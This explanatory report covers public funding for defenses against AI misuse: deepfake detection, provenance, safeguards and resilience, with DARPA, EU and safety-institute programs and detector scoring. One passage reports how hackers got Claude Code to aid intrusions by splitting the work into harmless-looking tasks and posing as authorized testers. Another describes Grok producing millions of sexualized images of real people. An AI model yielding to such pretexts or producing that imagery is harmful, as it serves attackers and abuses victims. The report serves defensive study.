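# Public Research Programs for Defenses Against AI Misuse: What They Funded, What Was Used and What Lasted

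## The threats, the kinds of defense and the public funders

Since 2016, governments in the United States, the European Union and Britain have funded research into technology that limits the harm people can do with AI. Most of the early money went to media forensics, which is software that detects altered pictures and videos. The research later expanded to detecting cloned voices and machine-written text, marking the origin of genuine media, testing AI models, and automatically repairing software that hackers might attack with AI's help.

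Much of this concerns synthetic content, which is text, images, audio or video wholly or partly made by AI. A deepfake is synthetic content that imitates a real person or event. The UK Government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* estimates that about eight million deepfakes were shared in 2025, up from half a million in 2023. It gives no method for either figure, so the figures are better evidence that deepfakes are increasing than of how many there are.

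### Four misuses

Public programs have aimed mainly at impersonation fraud, sexual deepfakes, disinformation and AI-assisted hacking.

A fraud at Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, is among the costliest impersonations on record. In February 2026 Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with a transaction abroad. He then received a phone call from someone using an AI clone of a senior lawyer's voice. The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, and €95 million went to foreign accounts, mainly in China and Hong Kong. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) relies on two unnamed sources for this account. About €53 million was recovered and some €36 million is missing, which leaves around €6 million unexplained.

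The largest documented burst of sexual deepfakes came from a mainstream product, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that has a public account on the social network X. From December 31, 2025, users flooded that account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate that there were more than three million sexualized images. Its estimate is higher partly because it also counted images of men and children. It extrapolated its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children from 101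 in the sample.

A recent example of disinformation came before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026, when deepfakes of celebrities told Americans for weeks not to vote for Democrats. US intelligence attributes the campaign to Russia, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026). The two lawmakers who described the Russian effort to Politico, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, sit on their chambers' intelligence committees and are both Democrats. Finding out who made such fakes is hard, but finding out how many votes they changed is harder, and that makes it difficult to judge whether a program against disinformation worked.

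AI-assisted hacking doesn't require fake content. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations and broken into a few of them. The AI did most of the work, and people stepped in for a handful of decisions. The hackers got the model to cooperate by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks and telling it that it was helping a security firm with authorized tests.

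### Four kinds of defense

The defenses are easiest to tell apart when compared against the same attack, such as a fraud alleged by American prosecutors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) announced charges against three people arrested in Spain and Britain. Prosecutors allege that the group took more than $129 million from companies around the world between July 2024 and February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026). No court has tested the allegations. In the alleged scheme, an employee in accounting first received an email about a confidential deal, apparently from the chief executive. The employee then got a call in which AI imitated the chief executive's voice and referred them to an outside lawyer. An accomplice posing as the lawyer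 eventually told the employee where to wire the money.

Detection means judging from the content itself whether AI generated it or someone manipulated it. A research team normally trains a model on known fakes and known genuine items. The model scores each new item, and its operator chooses the score above which it raises an alarm. Many detectors look for statistical traces that a generator leaves behind. Others look for errors of meaning, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. That example comes from Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), a program of DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research. SemaFor also funded two related tasks, attribution (inferring what person or organization a piece of media came from) and characterization (determining whether its maker meant harm).

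A bank could run a detector on its phone lines and show a warning while the fake chief executive was still talking. The detector might miss the fake because phone lines compress speech and lose some of the traces of synthesis, or because the fraudsters used a generator newer than any in its training data. In the case of the lawyer's call, one defendant allegedly posed as lawyers, using the names of real attorneys and a handwritten script. If the defendant spoke in their own voice, even a perfect detector would have correctly passed the call as human speech.

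Provenance is information on where content came from and how people changed it. It can be conveyed in three ways. Signed metadata is a record of origin and edits that a camera or program attaches to a file, with a cryptographic signature that reveals later tampering. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from the content and looks up in a database of known items.

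An ordinary phone call has none of these. American phone carriers sign the calling number, under a scheme called STIR/SHAKEN, but the signature doesn't cover the voice. A watermark would help if the voice-cloning service had added one and the bank had software to read it, but a fraudster can choose a generator that adds none. Real provenance can also make a lie more believable. *Deepfakes Don’t Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes one of the alleged emails from the indictment, which reached an employee of a New York investment bank through an electronic signature service, with a nondisclosure agreement attached. A check on the delivery route would probably have found a legitimate business tool.

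Safeguards are measures built into an AI model or service to stop it producing harmful output. A voice-cloning company can require people to read out a consent phrase before it copies their voices, and can close the accounts of customers who clone strangers. These measures stop only fraudsters who use that company, and a fraudster who runs a voice model on their own computer can usually remove its safeguards. Safeguards can also leave gaps within a single firm, as the Grok episode shows. X restricted image generation on Grok's public account to paying users on January 8 and a week later barred requests for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues reported that neither limit applied to Grok's own app or website.

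Resilience is the capacity of people, institutions and systems to limit harm when an attack or a fake gets through. At the New York bank, the employee believed the story and authorized a wire of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it. A month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same scam. The indictment includes no reason for the back office's decision, so nobody can tell whether a particular rule stopped the wire. Brinsa, who runs a firm that advises companies on AI risk, recommends calling the chief executive on a number the company already has and having someone who wasn't on the call confirm the receiving account.

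The alleged fraudsters had prepared for that kind of caution. If the employee asked who else knew about the deal, their script said to answer that nobody else had signed the nondisclosure agreement yet. Procedures are also weaker when a senior person gives the order, as the chairman did at Fideuram. The bank later noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities abroad, which led to the recovery of a little over half of the money.

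Each defense depends on different parties to put it in place. Banks have to install detectors or payment rules, AI companies have to build safeguards, and provenance is of little use until device makers, software companies and phone carriers agree on a format. A research grant can produce a detector, but it cannot by itself make a phone carrier adopt a standard.

### How to read a detector's score

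Three numbers come up wherever researchers report on detectors, and the most common of them is the least useful to a bank.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. AUC measures how well a detector ranks items, regardless of the threshold for raising an alarm. This makes it useful for comparing detectors in a competition, but two detectors with the same AUC can perform very differently at a given threshold. Suppose detector A scores every fake above 95% of the genuine recordings and below the remaining 5%. Its AUC is 0.95. Detector B scores 90% of the fakes above everything genuine and scatters the other 10% at random among the genuine scores, so its AUC is 0.90 plus half of 0.10, which is also 0.95. If a bank will tolerate no false alarms, B catches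 nine fakes in ten and A catches none.

The false positive rate is the share of genuine items that a detector wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of fakes among all the items it has to judge. The two together decide whether an alarm means anything. Write *b* for the base rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *d* for the share of fakes that the detector catches. Then

share of alarms that are real fakes = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

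Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls a month, ten of them fake, and uses a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. The detector would catch nine fakes but also flag about 1,000 genuine callers, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Staff would soon learn to ignore it. In a laboratory test where half the recordings are fake, about 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct at the same setting. For even half of the bank's alarms to be real, the detector could flag no more than about one genuine call in 11,000. A program manager who reads a high score in a final report therefore needs to know the proportion of fakes in the test and how it compares with the proportion where the tool will be used.

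### Three kinds of public funder

DARPA has no laboratories of its own. It hires program managers, usually for three to five years, and each of them builds a program around a capability that nobody has yet. MediFor (Media Forensics), its first program on manipulated images, is typical. DARPA began from the observation that no platform existed for a complete and automated forensic analysis of an image, and set out to build one. The manager publishes a call for proposals, picks teams from universities and companies and puts them under contract. The work runs in fixed phases with tests along the way, and the manager can drop a team or change its task between phases. (DARPA also pays through prizes, as it did in the AI Cyber Challenge.)

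The expected customers are other parts of the US government, above all the military and the intelligence agencies. DARPA doesn't maintain products, so the manager has to arrange a transition, the handover of a research result to an organization that will use, sell or maintain it. This arrangement gives one person the power to move quickly, but its weakness is that the funding usually ends at about the same time as the person who knows the work best leaves.

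Horizon Europe, the EU's research program for 2021 to 2027, spreads the decisions more widely. The European Commission publishes calls for proposals, divides them into topics and describes the scope and expected impact of each topic. Organizations apply in groups, and outside experts score the proposals. A research consortium normally needs at least three independent members from three different countries. The winners get a grant, typically for about three years. Under the "research and innovation actions" scheme, the grant can cover all of their eligible costs.

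The vera.ai project, which builds tools against disinformation, went through this process. CORDIS, the Commission's database of funded projects, lists it under a 2021 call, with a coordinator near Thessaloniki in Greece. The partners include the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the news agency AFP and the European Broadcasting Union, whose journalists and fact-checkers were to validate the results. The intended users are therefore part of the project from the start, whereas a DARPA manager has to find them. But the consortium has to describe its work in a proposal well before starting, and a three-year plan for catching fakes can become outdated. The grant also ends on a set date, whether or not any partner has a budget for running the tools.

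AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI and support research on its risks. The British one, founded in 2023, is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Their own staff do much of the work, testing models from AI companies, sometimes before release, to see what help the models would give an attacker and how easily the safeguards break. Outside research gets comparatively little money. The British institute's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profit organizations in Britain and abroad. An earlier scheme, the Systemic Safety Grants, funded 20 projects on society's resilience to AI risks.

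The AI Security Institute's terms for the Challenge Fund show what a small grant involves. An applicant first sends a short expression of interest and hears back within 12 weeks. Shortlisted applicants spend about four to six weeks on a full application, with help from a member of the institute's staff, then wait up to 12 more weeks for a decision. The project starts within four weeks of signing. The process can therefore take up to 34 weeks, not counting the time needed to agree the contract. The institute normally pays at the end, once it has approved a final report, though it may agree to part payments at milestones. Paying at the end avoids spending public money on unfinished work, but presumably it also deters small organizations that can't cover salaries for a year. Applicants had to propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding", a condition that is easy to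 write into a call but hard to check afterwards. It requires additionality, the part of a result that would not have happened, or would have come later, without the public money.

### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

| Year | Programs |
|---|---|
| 2016 | MediFor and the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in automated hacking and repair (both DARPA); InVID, on verifying online video (EU) |
| 2018 | WeVerify, successor to InVID (EU) |
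| 2019 | Call for proposals for SemaFor (DARPA) |
| 2022 | vera.ai (EU) |
| 2023 | AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA); AI Safety Institute (Britain) |
| 2024 | US AI Safety Institute; AI FORCE, open contests in spotting AI-generated images (DARPA); Systemic Safety Grants (Britain) |
| 2025 | Challenge Fund (Britain); final of the AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA) |
| 2026 | Deepfake detection evaluation framework and Deepfake Detection Challenge (Britain) |

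## Choosing between detection, provenance and resilience

Few funders can afford every kind of defense, and a defense that works against bank fraud can be useless against a disinformation campaign. The main considerations are who will use the result, how fast attackers will adapt to it, whether it works without other organizations' cooperation, and whether industry would pay for it anyway.

### What speaks for each kind of defense

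Detection suits people who have time to check its results. *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)*, by the program's manager, Turek (2019), gave bidders a final target of catching 90% of fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine items. If one item in a hundred is fake, a detector that meets this target will catch 90 fakes in every 10,000 items and wrongly flag 495 genuine ones, so roughly one alarm in six or seven will be real. An intelligence analyst whose job is to check flagged items can work with that many false alarms, but they make the detector unsuitable for a teacher deciding whether a student cheated.

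The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in 2024, likewise considers many detectors better suited to experts, such as forensic investigators and staff at social media platforms. Its *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content* also cites early evidence that detectors are more likely to flag English essays by people who learned English as a second language.

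Provenance should be easier for the public to use, since a signature is either valid or not. But a missing signature means little while most genuine files don't have one, and how people interpret such labels is still an open question, according to the Network. Resilience can work without technical judgment. For example, an employee can call the chief executive back on a known number without having to judge whether the audio is genuine.

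Attackers can quickly make a detector ineffective. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) describes a fear among analysts that developers of deepfake generators will rapidly fix whatever flaws detectors find. Generative adversarial networks, a common way of making deepfakes, already work like this. One neural network produces fakes, a second tries to spot them, and the first improves until the second can no longer tell fake from real. An attacker could use a publicly available detector as the second network.

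Provenance doesn't depend on flaws in the fake, but attackers can target the mark itself. According to the Network, even the strongest watermarks can be attacked, current text watermarks don't survive translation, and a forger can attach a false record of origin. It also cites researchers who find watermarks reliable against less sophisticated adversaries. Someone who makes a fake with a phone app probably won't bother to remove the watermark, but an intelligence service can. Resilience depends least on the quality of the fake. Fraudsters adapt to procedures too, as the script about the nondisclosure agreement showed, but a callback works as well against a perfect imitation as against a crude one.

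Detection needs the least cooperation, because an analyst can run a detector on a file without help from whoever made or shared it. Provenance needs camera makers, software companies and platforms to preserve the same information as a file passes between them. The Network lists several competing or overlapping schemes, including C2PA, a widely known specification for signed metadata, and ISCC, a standard for fingerprints. It describes adoption as growing but still at an early stage. Resilience also requires many organizations to change what they do, but each benefits from its own changes. For example, a bank that introduces callbacks is safer even if no other bank does.

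Whether industry would pay is the hardest of the four questions because the answer changes over time. Route Fifty's *DARPA wants better detection of doctored images* (2015) reported that DARPA had pointed to a lack of commercial tools for detecting manipulated images. By 2023, the Congressional Research Service noted that companies were investing in automated detection. Their investment weakens the general case for public money, but some users are still unprofitable to serve. For example, most research on detecting machine-written text has covered English and other languages with plenty of data, so a funder could add more by paying for work in a neglected language.

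Companies have to build provenance products in any case, so public money probably adds more by paying for independent tests, whose results may embarrass the companies. The same is true of safeguards. The Network observes that well-resourced companies do much of the work on preventing sexual deepfakes, and it wants independent academics to do more. The case for publicly funding resilience is mixed, since banks have good reason to pay for their own procedures but nobody profits much from teaching the public to be skeptical.

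A defense agency with its own analysts has a reasonable case for funding detection if it budgets for rebuilding the detector. A government worried about fraud might get more from better payment procedures, which would stop fraud even when nobody can detect the fake. Provenance makes most sense for a funder that can bring manufacturers and platforms together or persuade lawmakers to require a standard.

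### DARPA chose its own side's analysts

DARPA chose detection because of its customers' needs. According to the summary in HigherGov's *Media Forensics (MediFor)* (2015), DARPA's 2015 solicitation for MediFor said that image manipulators had an advantage, which DARPA wanted to eliminate. Route Fifty reported that DARPA said analysts relied so heavily on their own background and experience that their work was "more art than science". The standard example of the danger was a photograph of a missile test that Iran released in 2008, which American newspapers put on their front pages before anyone established that it was fake. DARPA's *Media Forensics* added that existing tools were not robust, didn't work at scale and covered only some aspects of authentication.

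By 2019, the attackers' speed had become a reason for a second DARPA program, SemaFor. In its *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), DARPA told bidders that a skilled adversary could mask low-level statistical fingerprints, such as the noise pattern of a camera's sensor, relatively easily. SemaFor focused instead on errors of meaning, especially those an attacker could remove only with much better algorithms, more training data or more computing power. This is a sensible way to choose between detectors, because the aim is to make attacks take more effort and resources, and a detector can do that even if it eventually fails.

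The same answers listed the intelligence agencies, parts of the Defense Department and law enforcement as the main recipients, with social media platforms as a possibility. The program focused on English, although DARPA acknowledged that its partners might want other languages. DARPA could test a detector, hand it to an agency and count that as a transition without any cooperation from camera makers or platforms. A provenance program would have depended on such companies, over which DARPA had no authority.

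DARPA's funding shifted from MediFor to SemaFor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2020), MediFor received $17.5 million in fiscal year 2019 and $5.3 million in 2020, while SemaFor received $9.7 million in 2020, with $17.6 million planned for 2021. For 2024 DARPA requested $18 million, $4 million less than Congress had provided for 2023, so the 2023 figure was about $22 million.

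DARPA tried another approach to impersonation in its Active Social Engineering Defense program, which aimed to build bots that would handle a user's communications, spot attempts to trick the user and investigate whoever was behind them. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) explains that defending against such attacks then fell entirely to users. It puts the program's cost at $10.0 million in 2018 and $15.5 million in 2019, with $13.0 million requested for 2020. Taking the burden off the employee is appealing after the bank frauds, in which the fraudsters worked entirely on managing one person's doubts. The approach differs somewhat from detection in media forensics, because a message written entirely by a human can still be an attack.

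DARPA's media forensics programs could supply only detectors. In GovCIO Media's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media*, Turek compared detectors to spam filters and called for policy measures and "a more robust society" as well.

### The European Commission chose audiences

In its calls, the Commission put more weight on who would use the tools than on which technique the tools used. The 2021 call that led to vera.ai, published on CORDIS as *AI to fight disinformation (RIA)*, required applicants to choose between tools for media professionals and tools for citizens. The Commission gave two main reasons for the call. During the COVID-19 pandemic, people had turned to news media while others spread dangerous falsehoods online. The people behind disinformation also already used AI, so researchers and journalists needed tools that were at least as sophisticated.

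The Commission asked for ways to help professionals detect deepfakes and follow their spread. It also wanted tools that compared sources and used context to help citizens judge a story themselves, which is closer to resilience. DevelopmentAid's *AI to fight disinformation (RIA)* (2021) lists an indicative budget of €13 million and 22 proposals. *"AI Against Disinformation" Cluster*, from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-backed network of fact-checkers and researchers, describes projects for both audiences. They include vera.ai, whose detectors are for professionals, and TITAN, which built a chatbot that coaches citizens through checking a claim.

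A second call in 2021 came from the security part of Horizon Europe. CORDIS's *Disinformation and fake news are combated* names police authorities and media organizations as the intended users and mass panic during a crisis as the feared outcome. The Commission asked for tools that were more accurate than people and could filter large amounts of material for investigators. It also required applicants to address both technology and society's ability to withstand disinformation "in a balanced way", with social scientists on the team. OPE Connect's *Disinformation and fake news are combated* (2021) gives an expected EU contribution of about €4 million per project. Requiring both defenses in one project avoids a choice between detection and resilience, but it can leave a consortium with a modest detector and a modest study of public attitudes.

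The Commission meant its 2023 follow-up call to bring the work closer to market. It measures this with technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale from a basic principle to a system proven in use. In the first media call, it asked projects to reach level 5 or 6, roughly a technology that works in a realistic setting. The target in CORDIS's *Through AI from Disinformation to Trust (IA)* was level 6 or 7, where 7 means a prototype in its actual operating environment. The Commission also widened the problem to include virtual reality and gaming, which it expected to make manipulation harder to detect.

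EuroAccess' *Through AI from Disinformation to Trust* lists a budget of €10 million, enough for two projects at the expected €5 million each. The grant would cover 70% of a company's costs, or 100% of a non-profit's, whereas the 2021 media call used a scheme that could pay everyone's eligible costs in full. The change is a rough test of whether industry will pay, since a company that covers 30% of its costs presumably expects some return. It doesn't show whether the company would have paid for the whole project without a grant.

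None of the three calls asked for watermarks or signed metadata. All three assumed that content would arrive without a reliable record of its origin and that somebody would have to examine it.

### The safety institutes' research agenda

The AI safety institutes began with a longer list of defenses. In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute's *Frontier Research on Mitigating Risks from Synthetic Content* called on public and private funders to support work on watermarks, authentication, detection and safeguards. It also described a pressing need for social science research on how synthetic content affects trust and how to address its use in fraud.

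The Network developed its own agenda around its first meeting that November. Australia and Canada led the publication, which came out around the Network's July 2025 meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Eight countries and the European Commission support the text, which doesn't bind any member. The United States isn't among the supporters, although it was the Network's first chair and had a representative in Vancouver.

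The Network's central judgment is that no single technique can reliably protect against the risks of unidentified synthetic content. Its reasons are that researchers disagree about how well provenance techniques work, that metadata is technically hard to keep intact and secure across platforms, and that detectors are unreliable in many real settings. This judgment concerns deception, but sexual images of real people do harm even when everyone knows they are fake, so a perfect detector wouldn't have undone the damage from Grok. The Network therefore treats safeguards separately from provenance techniques.

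The first question is how to evaluate and improve safeguards against misuse. One suggested method is concept erasing, in which developers retrain a model to suppress sexual output without making its other pictures worse. Another line of work would test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, the additional training that customers use to adapt a model. Early research suggests that even small, apparently harmless adjustments can weaken safeguards. Models that accept several kinds of input pose a further problem, because a picture and an instruction that each look harmless can together produce a harmful result.

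The second question is how to evaluate provenance and detection as people use them. The Network found few systematic, realistic tests of either. It wants tests of how easily attackers can remove, alter or forge watermarks, and datasets that resemble the synthetic content people encounter. It also wants researchers to map how standards interact when files cross devices and platforms, because many security and privacy problems appear only then. Some goals conflict, since a watermark that nobody can remove also lets others track the content, and any personal information in it, without the consent of the person concerned.

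Third, the Network asks how synthetic content and the defenses against it affect society. It knows little about how fakes change public trust or how people respond to labels, and it worries that labels could widen existing inequalities between countries. It also asks whether someone could use such systems to discredit genuine material. The Congressional Research Service reports that opponents of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, claimed that a video meant to show he was in good health was a deepfake. They later cited it as part of their justification for an attempted coup. Outside experts couldn't determine whether the video was authentic. A trustworthy record of the video's origin might have helped more than another detector, if Bongo's opponents had been willing to believe it.

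The fourth question covers new approaches, such as text watermarks that survive translation, detectors that falsely flag second-language writers less often, and methods that use account details and activity as well as content. The Network also asks how people can work with detectors in risky situations, such as when journalists and fact-checkers examine a suspected deepfake.

The agenda is of limited use as a guide to spending because, as the Network says, its list is not ranked by importance. A funder could use it to justify almost any project on synthetic content. The judgment that no technique is reliable alone supports combining defenses only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. Watermarks and detectors partly do, since a fraudster who chooses a generator that adds no watermark may still leave traces that a detector can find. But compression and small edits can damage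 both the watermark and the traces. Callbacks and payment checks fail for other reasons, so they complement either technique better. The agenda has much less on such procedures than on techniques for examining content.

### The $11 million pledge

The Network announced the agenda's first funding in November 2024. In a fact sheet on the Network's launch, NIST (2024), the American standards agency, put it at "more than $11 million" from government agencies and philanthropies. Six contributions make up the total, in millions of US dollars:

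Governments: 3.80 (USAID) + 1.42 (Australia) + 1.80 (Korea, one year) = 7.02

Others: 3.00 (Knight Foundation) + 1.00 (AI Safety Fund) + 0.25 (Omidyar Network) = 4.25

Total: 7.02 + 4.25 = 11.27

The headline total adds up only if it counts a single year of Korean money. Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, or $7.2 million, and counting all of it would bring the total to $16.67 million. The headline total therefore understates Korea's commitment, and it also combines commitments of different lengths. Australia's share is also annual, with no end date, while the USAID money was for one fiscal year.

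The USAID share is the least certain to have gone to synthetic content. USAID, the American foreign aid agency that the government closed in 2025, meant its $3.8 million to strengthen AI research and skills in partner countries, and synthetic content was only one part of that. Without USAID, the pledge comes to $7.47 million, of which $3.22 million is government money. The AI Safety Fund, whose $1 million was for safeguards, is an independently administered collaboration between leading AI developers and charitable partners, so it isn't purely philanthropic.

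Even at face value, the pledge was about half of what SemaFor alone received in 2023. The fact sheet also does not specify how much of the money was new. It says Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, "is investing" its share, which could describe work already under way. Working out what the pledge added would require CSIRO's earlier budget for the same work.

### Nine programs compared

The budgets in the table below aren't directly comparable, because DARPA's are for single fiscal years and those for the European calls cover whole projects. Few come directly from the funder's own accounts. The Congressional Research Service published the figures for MediFor and SemaFor, services that republish calls supplied the European ones, and the Korean and Australian sums appear in the American fact sheet. DARPA told SemaFor's bidders that it would give no breakdown of the money by technical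 area, so it isn't clear what share went to detecting fakes rather than evaluating the detectors or explaining their results.

| Program | Years | Budget | Kind of defense | Intended user | Source of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediFor (DARPA) | 2016–2021 | $17.5m in 2019; $5.3m in 2020 | Detection | Military and intelligence analysts | Congressional Research Service |
| SemaFor (DARPA) | Call in 2019; four years planned | $9.7m in 2020; about $22m in 2023 | Detection | Intelligence, defense and law enforcement | Congressional Research Service |
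| Active Social Engineering Defense (DARPA) | 2018–2020 budgets | $10.0m; $15.5m; $13.0m requested | Automated blocking of attempts to trick users | Defense Department staff | DARPA |
| AI to fight disinformation (EU) | Call in 2021 | €13m | Detection or resilience | Media professionals or citizens | DevelopmentAid |
| Disinformation and fake news are combated (EU) | Call in 2021 | About €4m per project | Detection and resilience | Police and media organizations | OPE Connect |
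| Through AI from Disinformation to Trust (EU) | Call in 2023 | €10m | Mainly detection | Media professionals and other end users | EuroAccess |
| Synthetic content research (Korea) | Four years, announced in 2024 | $1.8m a year | Detection, prevention and mitigation | Not stated | NIST |
| Synthetic content research (CSIRO, Australia) | Yearly, announced in 2024 | A$2.2m a year | Identification and mitigation | Not stated | NIST |
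| Safe and responsible AI abroad (USAID) | 2025 fiscal year | $3.8m, only partly for synthetic content | Research and capacity building | USAID partner countries | NIST |

Detection appears in most of the rows. None of the programs is mainly about provenance, although the Korean and Australian descriptions are broad enough to include it. One likely reason is that provenance requires cooperation. The fact sheet lists no user for the results of the Korean and Australian programs. DARPA and the Commission named their users before the research began, so a later evaluator can ask them whether the tools were useful.

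## Running a detection program: DARPA's MediFor and SemaFor

DARPA ran MediFor from 2016 to 2020 and SemaFor from 2020 to September 2024. MediFor's researchers mostly looked for traces that editing leaves in a picture or video. SemaFor's researchers also looked for contradictions between parts of a story and tried to work out who had made a fake and why. NIST published detailed scores for MediFor, so outsiders can judge that program's research much better than SemaFor's.

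### MediFor's three levels of evidence

MediFor's teams looked for digital, physical and semantic evidence of manipulation. Digital evidence is in the pixels and the file. For example, a camera's sensor and software leave a faint noise pattern across a photograph, and a tank pasted in from another photograph will probably have a different pattern. Physical evidence is in the scene, such as shadows that could not all come from one sun. Semantic evidence comes from comparing the item with other information. If someone says a photograph shows a particular hurricane, software can compare it with other photographs of that storm.

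These kinds of evidence fail in different conditions. Heavy compression can erase a noise pattern but leave the shadows intact, while a photo taken on an overcast day has no shadows to check. Comparison requires other information about the event, which may not be available in the first hour. The teams therefore built many separate detectors. Turek told GovCIO Media that each one gave an item an integrity score, and that further algorithms combined the scores into a summary. Analysts could then start with the items that scored lowest.

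A single score is useful for sorting but doesn't help an analyst much in deciding what to do next. People edit photographs for many innocent reasons, so a low score may only mean that a photographer brightened the sky. DARPA's *Tactical Technology*, a budget document from February 2018, includes plans for methods to determine whether a manipulation made an item unsuitable for its intended use.

The program also produced models of how particular public figures, such as the president, move their heads and facial muscles. Software compared a suspect video with the model of the person it appeared to show. The method needs plenty of genuine footage of that person, so it protects a president better than someone who is rarely filmed.

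### The Media Forensics Challenge

NIST tested the teams every year from 2017 to 2020, first in the Nimble Challenge and later under the name Media Forensics Challenge. *2020 MediFor Challenge Evaluation Overview* (Fiscus, Guan et al., 2020) describes six tasks in the last round. The basic one was to decide whether an image or video had been manipulated and, if so, where. Three others were to determine whether one image contained part of another, whether a photograph came from a claimed camera and whether it showed a claimed event. The remaining two were to find related images in a collection of about two million and to reconstruct the order in which someone had edited them. NIST calls these two "provenance" tasks, but the software had to infer an image's history from the images themselves, without signatures or watermarks.

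NIST needed fakes with a complete record of their edits, because nobody can reliably reconstruct every edit afterwards. So people edited images while a journaling tool recorded each step, and software generated further versions, for example at six levels of compression. Fiscus and colleagues found that testing every combination of edits would far exceed the execution budget. They calculated that 70 kinds of edit, applied one at a time at two strengths with 125 examples each, would require 17,500 images. But a typical fake in the 2019 test involved about four edits in a row, and covering every such sequence would require 70⁴ × 2 × 125 images, or about six billion.

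The table below shows the best results for detecting manipulation. The 2018 figures come from *2018 Media Forensics Challenges (MFC18)* (Lee, Yates and colleagues, 2020). The last column gives the share of fakes caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of genuine items.

| Test | Best AUC | Fakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 2018 | 0.83 | 47% |
| Videos, 2018 | 0.59 | 12% |
| Images, 2020 | 0.81 | 44% (runner-up, also 0.81) |
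| Videos, 2020 | 0.92 | 27% |
| Videos with metadata, 2020 | 0.99 | 94% |

NIST changed the test images each year, so the slightly lower top image score in 2020 than in 2018 doesn't show that detectors stopped improving. The field was uneven, however. Among the 17 teams that entered the 2018 image test, the median AUC was 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The 2020 winner, a company called Mayachitra, scored more than 0.99 on the images it had used for training and validation but 0.81 on NIST's images, so a program manager who saw only the company's own results would have overestimated the detector.

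The 2020 video result shows that a detector with a high AUC can still miss most fakes when its false-alarm rate is kept low. Suppose an analyst receives 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector with an AUC of 0.92 would catch 27 fakes and wrongly flag 495 genuine videos, so only about one in 19 flagged videos would be fake. The detector that also used metadata would catch 94 fakes with the same number of false alarms. But only two teams entered that version of the test, and metadata is easy to strip or rewrite. It is more useful for a file from a seized phone than for a clip that has passed through several social networks.

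Some detectors work only on certain items. Software that checks the lighting on faces, for example, can't assess a picture of an empty street. NIST therefore also published "opt-in" scores, which didn't penalize a system for declining to answer (Guan and Fiscus, 2020, *Media Forensics Challenge Evaluation Overview Talk on ARO Sponsored Workshop*). The best opt-in AUC for images in 2020 was 0.855, from a system that answered for 63% of them. Opt-in scoring is a fair way to test a specialized tool, but a buyer needs to know both the AUC and the share of images the system answered for.

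A high score on one type of fake can also be misleading. A system made by Kitware, an American software company, reached an AUC of 0.954 on images processed the way social media sites process them, although it gave an answer for only 27% of them. NIST compared manipulated images with genuine ones without controlling for other differences, so the system may partly have detected the processing rather than the manipulation.

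The teams did worst at showing where an image had changed. NIST scored this on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation between the region the software marked and the edited region. The best score for images was 0.26 in 2018 and 0.25 in 2020. The best score for finding the altered stretch of a video was 0.003 in 2020. DARPA had wanted MediFor's platform to provide detailed information on how an item had been manipulated, and these scores suggest it was still far from doing so.

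In 2018 NIST also ran what Lee and colleagues believed was the first challenge in detecting manipulations made with generative adversarial networks (GANs). The design was flawed because many of the test images also contained ordinary edits, such as a change in color balance, so a detector could succeed without picking up the AI manipulation. Lee and colleagues urged caution in interpreting the results. By 2020, patches filled in by a GAN were, on average, the hardest to locate of 24 kinds of edit.

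### SemaFor's division of labor

Turek explained SemaFor to bidders with an invented news story. In the text, a violent crowd gathered outside the US Capitol on a rainy spring day to protest cuts to Social Security. In the accompanying recording, a speaker welcomes people on a beautiful spring day, and there is cheering. Detection software would find evidence of a protest in both the text and the recording, but of violence only in the text. Attribution software would flag that the named author normally covers technology and that the vocabulary suggests a different writer. Characterization software would classify the story as malicious because of its many contradictions, the unsupported word "violent" and the false claim that it came from a respected news agency.

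The example also shows how such software could wrongly flag a true story, since a technology reporter sometimes covers a protest and an editor can attach the wrong recording by mistake. Turek asked bidders how they would handle the software's own errors in interpreting a picture or recording, which could produce false contradictions.

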